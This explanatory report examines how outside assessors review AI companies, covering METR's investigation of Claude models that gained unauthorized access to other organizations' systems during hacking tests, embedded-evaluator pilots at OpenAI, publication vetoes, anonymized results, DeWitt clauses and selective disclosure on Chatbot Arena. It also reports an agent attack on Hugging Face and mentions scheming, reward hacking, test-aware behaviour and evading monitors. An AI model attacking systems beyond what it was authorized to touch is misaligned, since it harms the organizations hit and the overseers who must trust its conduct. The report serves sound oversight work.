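In September 2026 Anthropic announced that METR would investigate four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during hacking tests. The agreement lets METR read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, so it can look for a wider pattern, which it could not do at OpenAI. It also permits Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with METR, so they have less need to guess what is safe to say.

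METR's first term with Anthropic is eight weeks, compared with six days on site at OpenAI. Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary, but both sides must agree to any extension, so Anthropic could still refuse one.

Preparing for outside review helped Anthropic uncover one of the incidents. In July it reported three, which it had found by searching about 141,000 transcripts. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, its staff found a set that the search had missed, which led them to a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or worse severity.

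Anthropic also revised its explanation before METR had reported anything. It had described the incidents in July as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe that the systems they attacked were part of a simulation. After further study, it concluded that its models had been biased toward believing this despite considerable evidence against it. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had said. This gives outside investigators a reason to treat a developer's first account as provisional, even when it is published in good faith.

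Anthropic released the transcript of the incident that concerned it most, which involved Claude Mythos 5, so other researchers can check Anthropic's reading of it without an agreement with the company. OpenAI's limit of 30 extracts allows much less checking, though most of its transcripts came from an internal model that OpenAI had more reason to keep secret.

As of November 23, 2026, METR's list of updates did not include a report on the Anthropic incidents. This is weak evidence that no report had appeared, because the list also leaves out the Hugging Face investigation. Even with wide access, METR may not be able to publish much of what it finds. For example, Anthropic heavily redacted METR's November study of Anthropic's research.

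## What terms govern assessors who work inside AI companies?

METR's investigators visited OpenAI three times after the Hugging Face break-in and had to ask the company for data. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to go further by hosting embedded assessments, in which outsiders work for a time inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators have a permanent place in AI labs, with access similar to that of employees. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), his proposal would let them publish relevant findings about risks, incidents and internal practices without editorial interference.

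OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded with a similar pledge on September 12. He promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Employees can usually search internal documents, question colleagues and follow up an odd result without negotiating each step, so the pledge implied that assessors could do much the same.

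Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued for this kind of access later that month. Outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release, and Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught the behavior behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could do serious harm inside the company long before release, for example by tampering with its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. And a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Apollo had a stake in the argument because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator. But the Hugging Face case supports the argument, since most of the agents involved ran on an unreleased model.

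### OpenAI's September principles

OpenAI published its own plan for outside assessors on September 22. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes four areas for review and seven principles for the work. Much of the plan concerns safety cases, which are structured arguments that a company is adequately managing the risks of some activity, such as training a model or letting staff use it. A safety case combines safety claims that are each specific enough to test with evidence. For example, if a company claimed that its monitor would catch any agent that switched off its own logging, an assessor could run trials and count how many the monitor missed.

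OpenAI wants assessors to judge whether the evidence in its safety cases is sound, whether its teams follow the conditions they set for themselves, and whether its training methods reward deception. It also wants them to use grey-box access to try to defeat its safeguards, and to run authorized tests under realistic conditions.

The principles endorse editorial autonomy for assessors, but they also let a developer request redactions and give it time to fix the problems an assessor finds before they are made public. These terms are less restrictive than those in the 2025 contract excerpts from OpenAI, which required the company's written approval before publication. But the principles don't bind a company as a contract does, so much still depended on what each agreement allowed.

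Giving a company time to fix a problem before publication makes most sense when publishing would help someone exploit the problem. A delay protects the public if, for example, an assessor finds a way past a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons. But an attacker would learn little from a report that a team ignored the conditions of its own safety case. Delaying that report mainly benefits the company, which can change its practice and present the finding as a problem it has already solved.

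### What the companies asked for in private

On October 13 Reuters reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had sought editorial control over assessors' reports. According to Radar Digital, Reuters relied on two people familiar with the negotiations and on documents it had examined. On October 5 both companies were still pressing for strict editorial restrictions, and Anthropic's talks with some evaluators continued until October 8. Some existing contracts already barred assessors from disclosing confidential information without the company's permission.

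The companies worried most that outsiders who saw internal systems and training methods would reveal trade secrets to competitors. They also discussed having employees monitor the assessors' work, and barring assessors from working at competing labs at the same time.

Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it already had a relationship with controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. But it acknowledged that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new organizations while it established a partnership with them. That approval right is hard to reconcile with Amodei's proposal that evaluators publish without editorial interference. Even established partners had gained control over publication only recently, since Anthropic still held a veto over METR's review in May.

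A new assessor arguably needs protection from a publication veto more than METR does, because it has less reputation to bargain with and fewer people would notice if its report never appeared. A developer has some reason to be careful with an organization that has not yet shown it can keep secrets, but a right to redact would address that concern.

OpenAI denied that it sought approval over the full text of assessments. It said its practice was to remove confidential information and let assessors say publicly when it had made substantial changes. This fits METR's account of how OpenAI handled its reports, but not the 2025 contract clause. OpenAI's denial does not show that Reuters was wrong, because a company's lawyers can ask for more in a draft contract than the company requires in practice.

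### The four pilots at OpenAI

On November 16 OpenAI announced pilot agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit lab that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire specializes in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model's network. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. He thinks the pilots plausibly meet the Accord but fears that OpenAI is retreating from Altman's stronger pledge.

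The table shows what each assessor will study and the main material it will use.

| Assessor | Subject | Material |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected public and unreleased models, versions saved during training, training data and records, monitoring systems, some researchers |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | The internals of models |
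| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including what its tests and monitors missed | Saved versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well by cheating) | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts, safety case documents |

METR can set its own priorities for studying the chosen reinforcement learning run and revise its searches and experiments as it learns more. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by trial and error as the training system rewards some results over others. METR also has a preliminary agreement with OpenAI for a second assessment, which would cover the systems that monitor the company's models.

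Apollo is sending six people for four months and will publish two reports, one on what training encourages and one on tests, internal use and detection. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) notes that Apollo has worked with OpenAI before, including on stress tests of training designed to prevent scheming, where a model secretly pursues aims of its own. That experience should help Apollo know where to look, but it also means Apollo may be judging methods it helped study, which is a mild conflict of interest even if no money is involved.

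Goodfire's pilot is the least like an outside check. OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for the results and will use them to improve safety, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A company that a developer might one day buy has a financial reason to stay on good terms with that developer, although the refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence.

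### Access, staff and disputes

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* groups its protocols under six headings: scoping, a secure on-site environment, oversight and dispute resolution, employee discussions and attestation, conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, and publication and disclosure periods. Transluce and Apollo have explained how several of these work in their agreements.

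OpenAI gives assessors some of the internal resources its own researchers use, based on what it thinks each evaluation needs. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which Transluce's staff can ask for more access and OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will publish what it requested, which requests OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

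Publishing the refusals gives OpenAI a reason to refuse fewer requests. Similar pressure helped the investigators of the Hugging Face attack get more transcripts, and Transluce has the right to apply it. But a list of refusals would leave out any records Transluce didn't know to request.

OpenAI must also approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and it can screen them for security risks, confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest. OpenAI provides the devices, workspace and computing power, and Transluce accepts no other compensation. Transluce can use some of its own tools and tests on the available models. Working on OpenAI's equipment keeps confidential information inside the company, but it may also let OpenAI see what the assessors are examining.

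If Transluce disagrees with a decision about access, redactions or other conditions, it first goes to its contact at OpenAI. It can then take the matter to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee. This committee is an oversight committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's nonprofit parent. If that doesn't resolve the disagreement, Transluce can raise its concerns with the committee directly. Transluce mentions no deadline for any of these steps in its account, and a two-week dispute would take up a third of the pilot.

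The committee will also receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. This is a safeguard because people with authority over OpenAI will know what the public version leaves out and can question the executives about it. However, the committee is part of the organization being assessed. Transluce describes no way to take a dispute to an arbitrator outside OpenAI, so its remaining option is to tell the public that it disagreed, as far as confidentiality allows.

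The protocols on conflicts and cooling-off periods address the companies' concern about assessors who work for several rivals. A cooling-off period is a required wait between two jobs that might conflict. Requiring one between assessments at different companies makes it less likely that someone will carry secrets from one to the next, even by accident. But so few people do this work that the wait would make it harder to run a study like METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered four companies at once. A wait before an assessor could take a job at OpenAI would address a different concern, that an author who hopes to work for the company may go easy on it.

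### What employees can tell an assessor

At OpenAI, Apollo may talk freely only with employees on a pre-approved list. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, it must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to NPR. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak with people not on the list.

This rule matters most for an employee who wants to report something managers would rather keep quiet, because OpenAI would learn of the contact before the conversation had properly begun. Employees may also remember the dismissals of three safety researchers, which Forlini (2026) covered in October in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

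Apollo cannot publish information based on discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose, hypothetically, that an engineer tells Apollo a monitor was switched off for a weekend. Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records and, if it found one, report it without OpenAI's attestation. If the records were outside its agreed access, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI for the records or an attestation. If OpenAI refused both, Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined to attest to something, but readers might never learn that the monitor had been off.

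There is a good argument for attestation, since employees can be wrong about work outside their own team and a formal statement commits the company to an answer it may later have to defend. But employees are especially useful to an assessor when they contradict the official account, which is also when the company has the strongest reason not to confirm what they said. The right to report a refusal helps, because readers would learn something from repeated refusals on one subject.

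### Can OpenAI remove unfavorable evidence?

OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable", according to an Apollo statement quoted by Mowshowitz. Apollo can also explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

But the confidential information that OpenAI may ask to remove includes the evidence for Apollo's conclusions, and most of what an assessor sees inside a company is confidential. If Apollo found that a particular reward had taught a model to hide its mistakes, the design of that reward would be both the evidence and a trade secret. OpenAI could legitimately have the design removed, even if it also had other reasons for wanting it gone. Apollo could then publish its conclusion but not the evidence for it, which is roughly the position METR was in after its autumn study at Anthropic.

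Transluce has editorial control over its report and can say publicly whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. But it probably does not make the final decision on redactions, because disagreements about them go up to OpenAI's executives and the committee. This is despite Transluce, like Apollo, describing OpenAI's power as a right to "request" redactions, which might suggest that an assessor can refuse.

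Transluce also agreed not to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will have access to at least one. This restriction could hide more than redactions do. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed deception by an internal model, it could tell the committee, but it could tell the public only if it found the same problem in a released model. These terms would have prevented anyone from publishing the August report on the Hugging Face attack as it stood, because most of the agents in it ran on an internal model. The restriction is hard to reconcile with the main argument for embedding assessors, which is that some of the worst risks arise before release.

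### Is this employee-level access?

Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees at all. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Von Arx said interviews help outside researchers find their blind spots. According to Mowshowitz, former OpenAI safety researchers also found the conditions unacceptable.

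The narrow scope may also affect the results. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that by December 4, Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed its pilot. The limits could leave Apollo unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. Researchers at Nightingale likewise said that Apollo might not reach a definitive finding. A statement that "Apollo found no evidence of subversion" could then sound reassuring even if Apollo never saw the records that would have contained the evidence.

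Apollo could at least say this publicly during the work. It had made the right to explain its conditions and limitations an essential part of the agreement, and calls this "meta-transparency". OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts, by contrast, made the terms themselves confidential.

In its defense, OpenAI says nobody has yet set standards for embedded assessments. It told NPR that it expected to deepen these relationships over time and to share what it learned with the industry. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. A limited pilot also lets OpenAI test its security with a few outsiders before it admits more, and a small team with six weeks might learn more from one set of tests than from unrestricted access to the company's files.

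Mowshowitz welcomes the program because its partners are credible, its questions are valuable, and OpenAI started it voluntarily, but he concludes that it does not meet Altman's commitment. The pilots could still lead to the access Altman promised. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, using broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details.

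### Anthropic's arrangements so far

Anthropic has put part of Amodei's proposal into practice through its two agreements with METR, one for the autumn study of its research and the other for the investigation of its hacking incidents. The second agreement lets employees share confidential information with METR, which is less restrictive than Apollo's list of approved contacts at OpenAI.

But METR did not have an employee's full access during the autumn study either. The next organization Anthropic invites in may start on worse terms than METR has now, because of the approval right that Anthropic described to Reuters.

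## What is lost when researchers may not name the model or the sponsor?

The assessors now working with OpenAI and Anthropic can at least say whose systems they are studying. Readers of other AI research have sometimes not been told which product a result concerned, or that the product's developer had paid for the research. Withholding the product's name mainly hurts people who have to choose or regulate a product. When the sponsorship is hidden, readers also lose a reason to examine the result more closely.

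### Models with color names

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before and after release. Its first technical results, published in May 2024, covered five language models already in public use (AISI, 2024). The institute called them Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow, and said only that major labs had released them. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) noted that readers also didn't know whether the institute had tested the latest versions.

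AISI found that the models answered more than 600 private chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with PhD-level training. When AISI asked harmful questions directly, Green complied with up to 28% of one private set. When AISI used fairly simple attacks of its own, the models complied with almost every question at least once in five attempts.

Readers could conclude that safeguards were weak across the industry. They could compare models by code name and see, for example, that Green also did worse than Purple and Blue on short software tasks. But a school that wanted to avoid Green when choosing a chatbot could not tell which model it was. AISI sent detailed findings to each developer, so Green's developer knew about the problem, but its customers did not. If that developer had published a much better refusal rate, no outsider could have shown that the two figures described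 the same model.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on two years of research on more than 30 systems, again without naming them. AISI wrote that it wanted to illustrate trends, not to compare models or developers. It had until then shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Even without names, the report therefore gave the public more information than before.

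A report can still show trends fairly well without names. In late 2023, models could complete fewer than 9% of the hacking tasks that AISI rates as apprentice level. By the time of the report, the best models completed half. AISI also found "universal jailbreaks", attacks that work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it had tested.

Names matter more for AISI's findings about whether safeguards had improved. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a working attack on one leading system, using a publicly known weakness. A second system took more than seven hours. The two were released six months apart. Without the names, readers can't tell whether one company had made a large improvement or the systems came from different companies, one of which might always have spent more on safeguards.

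AISI gave techniques from OpenAI and Anthropic as examples of the extra protection behind the better results, but it did not say whose recent systems still fell to basic, widely available jailbreaks. Readers cannot safely assume that the weak systems came from other companies, because AISI also found that protection depends partly on which systems a company chooses to give its best safeguards.

### When AISI does name models

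AISI names the models in some of its evaluations. It published named evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and of OpenAI's o1 a month later. In 2026 it named models regularly, including Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in posts on their hacking skills. Some of the named results are unflattering. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, carried out unauthorized attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

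AISI has also named Chinese models with public weights, such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which it could test without the developers' help. AISI had not listed a second Trends Report by late November, so it is unclear whether its broad comparisons will stay anonymous.

Even when researchers name the model, customers may not learn much about the product they are using. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. Only Anthropic identified the exact, fixed version it had tested for safety, though some of its figures came from other internal versions. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months. Someone who read a test from the start of that period would have learned little about the model sold under that name at the end.

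### The case for anonymity

Developers give the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) early access voluntarily, and they may be less willing to do so if the result is an embarrassing public ranking. AISI's findings can help users even when the models and developers aren't named. According to the UK government factsheet *AI Security Institute* (2025), companies work with AISI to strengthen their safeguards using its results. METR made a similar trade-off in its Frontier Risk Report by letting four companies have some facts presented without their names.

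A ranking could also mislead. In its 2024 tests, AISI used a different attack on each model, so a model might have looked weaker because AISI had found a better attack for it. Readers would probably have ignored that difference if they had seen company names beside the percentages.

But AISI's named results weaken the argument that companies will take part only if they stay anonymous. OpenAI and Anthropic were still working with it in 2025, after it had published named evaluations of their models. This isn't conclusive, since a company might accept a named report on one model and still refuse to appear in a table beside its rivals.

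Anonymity can also make attacks harder. If AISI announced that a particular product had weak safeguards, attackers would know where to start. This protection is probably small when the weakness is a well-known jailbreak, because an attacker could try it on every leading product in an afternoon. A hospital buying a chatbot is much less likely to run such tests. When an attack is newly discovered, publishing the method is more dangerous than naming the model. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarizes an article by AISI's Canadian counterpart that argues for maximum transparency combined with "selective disclosure", in which evaluators would withhold details such as jailbreak methods and sensitive test data. Evaluators could still name the model, perhaps after giving the developer time to fix the problem.

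### FrontierMath

In November 2024 Epoch AI, which studies AI progress, announced FrontierMath, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) of very difficult mathematics problems. The problems were valuable partly because they were new and unpublished. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a January 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a news article from the launch explaining that keeping the problems secret would stop AI companies from training on them.

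Readers did not know that OpenAI already had access to FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems, owned them, and had access to the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch was holding back. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

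Epoch also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the November announcement but received permission only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December. Epoch then added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support, but did not say who owned the problems or who had seen the answers. OpenAI had meanwhile reported o3's score on the benchmark.

In the LessWrong post, an Epoch contractor complained that mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologized and wrote that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them. The contract was only part of the reason they didn't know. Epoch acknowledged that it could have told contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, though not which one, and many didn't know even that. Any of them who would have objected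 to helping an AI company test its products lost the chance to refuse.

Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but Fortune (2025) quoted him calling this a "verbal agreement". There is no evidence in these accounts that OpenAI broke it. According to The Decoder, Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately, but wrote that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test on the held-back problems. Epoch was still preparing that set. Besiroglu had described it as unseen by OpenAI, but according to Epoch's fuller account, OpenAI would receive the problems without the solutions.

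OpenAI controlled when Epoch could reveal their relationship, so readers could not ask necessary questions about the score until after o3's announcement. These included whether OpenAI had seen the answers and what stopped it from using them. The secrecy did not itself make the score wrong.

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly without being asked. It also contacted existing contributors individually. It kept working with OpenAI, which had commissioned a harder set of problems.

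### Secrecy while an evaluation is under way

METR also keeps some of its relationships with developers secret, but usually for a shorter time. Only the researchers directly involved may know whose unreleased model METR is testing. Staff refer to the developer by the model's codename, as in "the playful-panda lab". New employees practice answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR's policy also warns them about less obvious leaks, such as a calendar entry on a meeting-room screen or a bet on a public prediction market.

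There is a good reason for temporary secrecy. If rivals and investors knew that METR had just received a model from a particular company, they could infer that a release was near. When METR publishes a report, it names the developer and describes the terms, which Epoch could not do when it launched FrontierMath. Readers therefore lose little from temporary secrecy if a report follows.

If no report follows, the public may never learn that METR was involved. Letting METR announce a review in progress, as it could for Anthropic's risk reports in the spring of 2026, would solve this problem. But this is harder to arrange for an unreleased model, whose existence may be secret.

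### DeWitt clauses

Software companies tried to control published tests long before AI developers did. A DeWitt clause is a license term that forbids customers from publishing benchmark results without the vendor's consent. It is named after David DeWitt, a database researcher whose published tests displeased the software company Oracle in the 1980s. The clause applies to ordinary customers, so a vendor can use it against researchers who never asked for special access.

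The best-known court case concerned Network Associates, which sold McAfee security software. A notice on many of its disks and on its download page barred customers from disclosing benchmark results or publishing reviews without its consent. In July 1999 the online magazine Network World Fusion published a comparison of six firewall products, including one from Network Associates, after the company had apparently refused permission. The Network Associates product did poorly, and the company protested, quoting the notice. It also demanded a correction or retraction, according to *State Standing Up for Users* (Dyck, 2002).

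New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued, and in January 2003 a state trial court ruled against the company. FindLaw's *The People of the State of New York v. Network Associates, Inc* reproduces the decision, which rested narrowly on the notice's wording. The notice introduced its restrictions as "other rules and regulations", but the license itself did not contain them and was, by its own terms, the entire agreement. The judge found the wording deceptive because customers could reasonably think some law or outside authority had banned reviews. Spitzer did not have to prove that it had fooled anyone.

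The court ordered the company to stop using the notice and to give the attorney general 30 days' warning before including any other language that restricted the right to publish tests. The judge would decide the penalties later.

The court did not decide whether a vendor could enforce a plainly worded ban in the license. Network Associates had submitted other companies' licenses as evidence that the industry accepted such bans, and the ruling did not invalidate those licenses. In *Court*, a post to a security mailing list, Smith (2003) wrote that the decision probably applied only in New York and that the company planned to appeal.

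According to FindLaw's *N.Y. Case Calls Software License Speech Restrictions Into Question* (2003), vendors defended these clauses by arguing that contact with the company would help reviewers test the latest version. Network Associates pursued this aim without a veto over publication by adopting a notice for new products that asked testers to contact it first to check that they had the current version. But New York presented a license printed after that change, in September 2001, that still restricted publishing benchmark results.

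### Do AI companies use them?

The Canadian AI developer Cohere has a similar and arguably broader ban. Its terms, updated in July (Cohere, 2026), prohibit customers from using its services for "benchmarking or conducting competitive analysis", and have contained a similar restriction since at least 2022. A traditional DeWitt clause restricts what a tester publishes, but under Cohere's wording, just running the test could break the terms. Together AI, which rents out access to models made by other companies, has a similar ban.

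Abraham and Bucknall count six of their nine developers as restricting benchmarking, though only Cohere does so explicitly. The other five (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI) restrict the use of their services for competing products, and Abraham and Bucknall argue that a company could stretch such wording to cover benchmarking. They note that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access under such a clause in July 2025, and that news reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

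That case involved a direct competitor, so it is weak evidence of how a university would be treated. As of November 2026, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid customers from building competing products, training competing models or reverse engineering the service. These restrictions do not mention benchmarks or published results. The terms also give customers ownership of the model's output. OpenAI's *Business terms* similarly bar customers from using output to develop competing models. A researcher who only measures a model and publishes the score does none of these things, but one who also trains models might have reason to worry.

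An ordinary customer can therefore have more freedom to publish than an assessor with privileged access. Someone who pays for Claude can name the model and publish its answers, which an assessor's NDA may forbid. The customer can also lose access, because Anthropic can end the contract without cause with 30 days' notice.

Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbor for people who benchmark models in good faith for academic research, auditing or governance. To qualify, researchers might have to explain their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the company within a set period. The safe harbor would protect tests of products that anyone can buy, but would not give researchers access to unreleased models.

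## How can control over publication mislead when every published finding is true?

A report can leave out a product's name and still be accurate in every sentence. Developers can also mislead the public without anyone publishing a falsehood, by influencing which reports appear, how they are worded and who writes them.

Suppose an assessor examines 200 AI developers, 100 unsafe and 100 safe. Its tests miss some problems and raise some false alarms, so it reports unfavorably on 80% of the unsafe developers and 20% of the safe ones, and favorably on the rest. If the assessor publishes everything, the public sees 100 unfavorable reports, 80 of them on unsafe developers, and 100 favorable reports, 20 of them on unsafe developers. A developer with an unfavorable report therefore has an 80% chance of being unsafe, and one with a favorable report has a 20% chance.

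### Missing reports

Now suppose developers withdraw half of the unfavorable reports, chosen at random. The public loses 40 reports on unsafe developers and 10 on safe ones. A third of the remaining 150 reports are unfavorable, compared with half before, so the industry looks safer than it is.

Readers can correct for this if they know that the assessor examined every developer. Of the 50 developers without a published report, 40 are unsafe, so a missing report implies an 80% chance that the developer is unsafe, the same as a published unfavorable report would have. Withdrawing the report hides the details but doesn't make the developer look safer to a careful reader.

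The public often doesn't know who has been through an assessment. Suppose the assessor examines only half of each group, and nobody outside knows which half. It examines 50 unsafe developers and writes 40 unfavorable reports, of which developers withdraw 20. It also examines 50 safe developers and writes 10 unfavorable reports, of which developers withdraw 5. These are the developers without a published report:

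| | Unsafe | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| Never assessed | 50 | 50 |
| Assessed, but withdrew the report | 20 | 5 |
| Total | 70 | 55 |

Silence now means a 56% chance that the developer is unsafe (70 out of 125), barely above the 50% a reader would have assumed with no information. If the assessor had examined only one developer in ten, silence would mean about a 51% chance.

The right to announce that an assessment is under way can therefore matter a lot. In this example, it raises a reader's estimate from 56% to 80% without revealing any of the report. METR had this right for its spring 2026 reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, but not for its Frontier Risk Report.

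### When silence is informative

Economists worked out the general principle by studying sellers who can stay silent but can't lie. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller with boxes of apples. Buyers know a box holds up to 100 apples and the seller knows the number. If the seller says "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". If the seller says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. So the seller does best by giving the true number.

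In a process called unraveling, the sellers with the best goods disclose their quality to distinguish themselves, which makes the silent sellers look worse. The best of the silent sellers then have a reason to disclose too, and so on until only the worst stay silent.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reached the same result for a salesman who may withhold data about a product but not falsify it. The buyer assumes that anything missing is unfavorable, so the salesman reveals everything. This works only if the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding data, which Milgrom acknowledged was an extreme assumption. He also considered a buyer who can take in only a few pieces of data, and found that the salesman could do best by reporting the most favorable ones. A developer has a similar opportunity when it condenses a long outside report into a paragraph of its system card.

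Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not affect their firm's future earnings. One explanation is that investors may not know whether a manager has any information to release. Silence then looks the same as ignorance, as *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) puts it. *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (2026) adds that people with bad evidence can pass for people with none. In the example above, readers cannot tell the 25 developers that withdrew reports from the 100 that never had one.

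Readers may draw the wrong conclusion when information is withheld, even if they know it exists. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had some participants decide whether to reveal information to others. These senders revealed good news and withheld bad news, but many receivers were not skeptical enough about silence unless they had repeated feedback. Readers of AI evaluations get little such feedback, since they seldom find out what a missing report contained. A careful reader should therefore arrive at the 80% figure, but many real readers would probably conclude something milder.

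### Private scores on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard now called Arena, is a real case in which readers didn't know how many results were missing. Its users ask a question, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The platform turns the votes into a score for each model.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some developers tested many private versions of a model and published only the score of the version they chose. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, or 43 including a separate leaderboard for models that read images. Google had 10, and academic labs had none. Many of the paper's authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

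Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even when each score was measured honestly. Each score is an estimate with some random error, so the highest of several is likely to be too high. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

Arena replied that the two scores had overlapping margins of error and that the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer that picks its best score takes advantage of this noise.

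The two sides also disagreed about the size of the effect. The paper gives inconsistent figures, with a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one passage and about 50 from testing 20 in another. Arena objected that these figures came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. The margins of error in the experiment with identical copies were about 20 points either way. With errors of that size, the best of 27 identical models would score roughly 20 points too high on average, so 100 points looks much too high for luck alone.

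But private versions of a model usually differ in more than luck. Two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models ranked between them, and new votes would not remove a real difference in quality. Arena thinks it is good if testing helps developers find their best model. This is reasonable as long as the public gets the version that earned the score. In April 2025, however, Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was customized to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025).

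Private testing also gives developers data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the platform's data, while 83 models with public weights had received less than a third between them. When they trained a model partly on Arena data, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by an AI model, so the experiment didn't show how much a developer would gain on the leaderboard itself.

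Singh and colleagues called private testing an undisclosed policy that favored a few companies. Arena said its rules for unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit several versions. It promised to state this explicitly, mark retired models, and label some scores provisional.

Arena's rules have since become stricter in some respects. Under its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on April 30, 2026, a model tested anonymously has a "preliminary" score until enough people have voted on it after its release. A developer that wants a score before its model is generally available must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. Once tests of a public model begin, Arena will not stop them.

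Developers can still test several anonymous versions, see the results privately and withdraw any of them. Singh and colleagues had wanted Arena to publish every score permanently and to set a public limit on private versions, for example three at a time, but the 2026 rules do neither. New votes correct for a lucky score, but readers still can't tell whether a model was its developer's only attempt or the best of 27. Publishing just the number of attempts would help them, much as announcing an assessment helps readers interpret a lack of published results.

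### Softened reports

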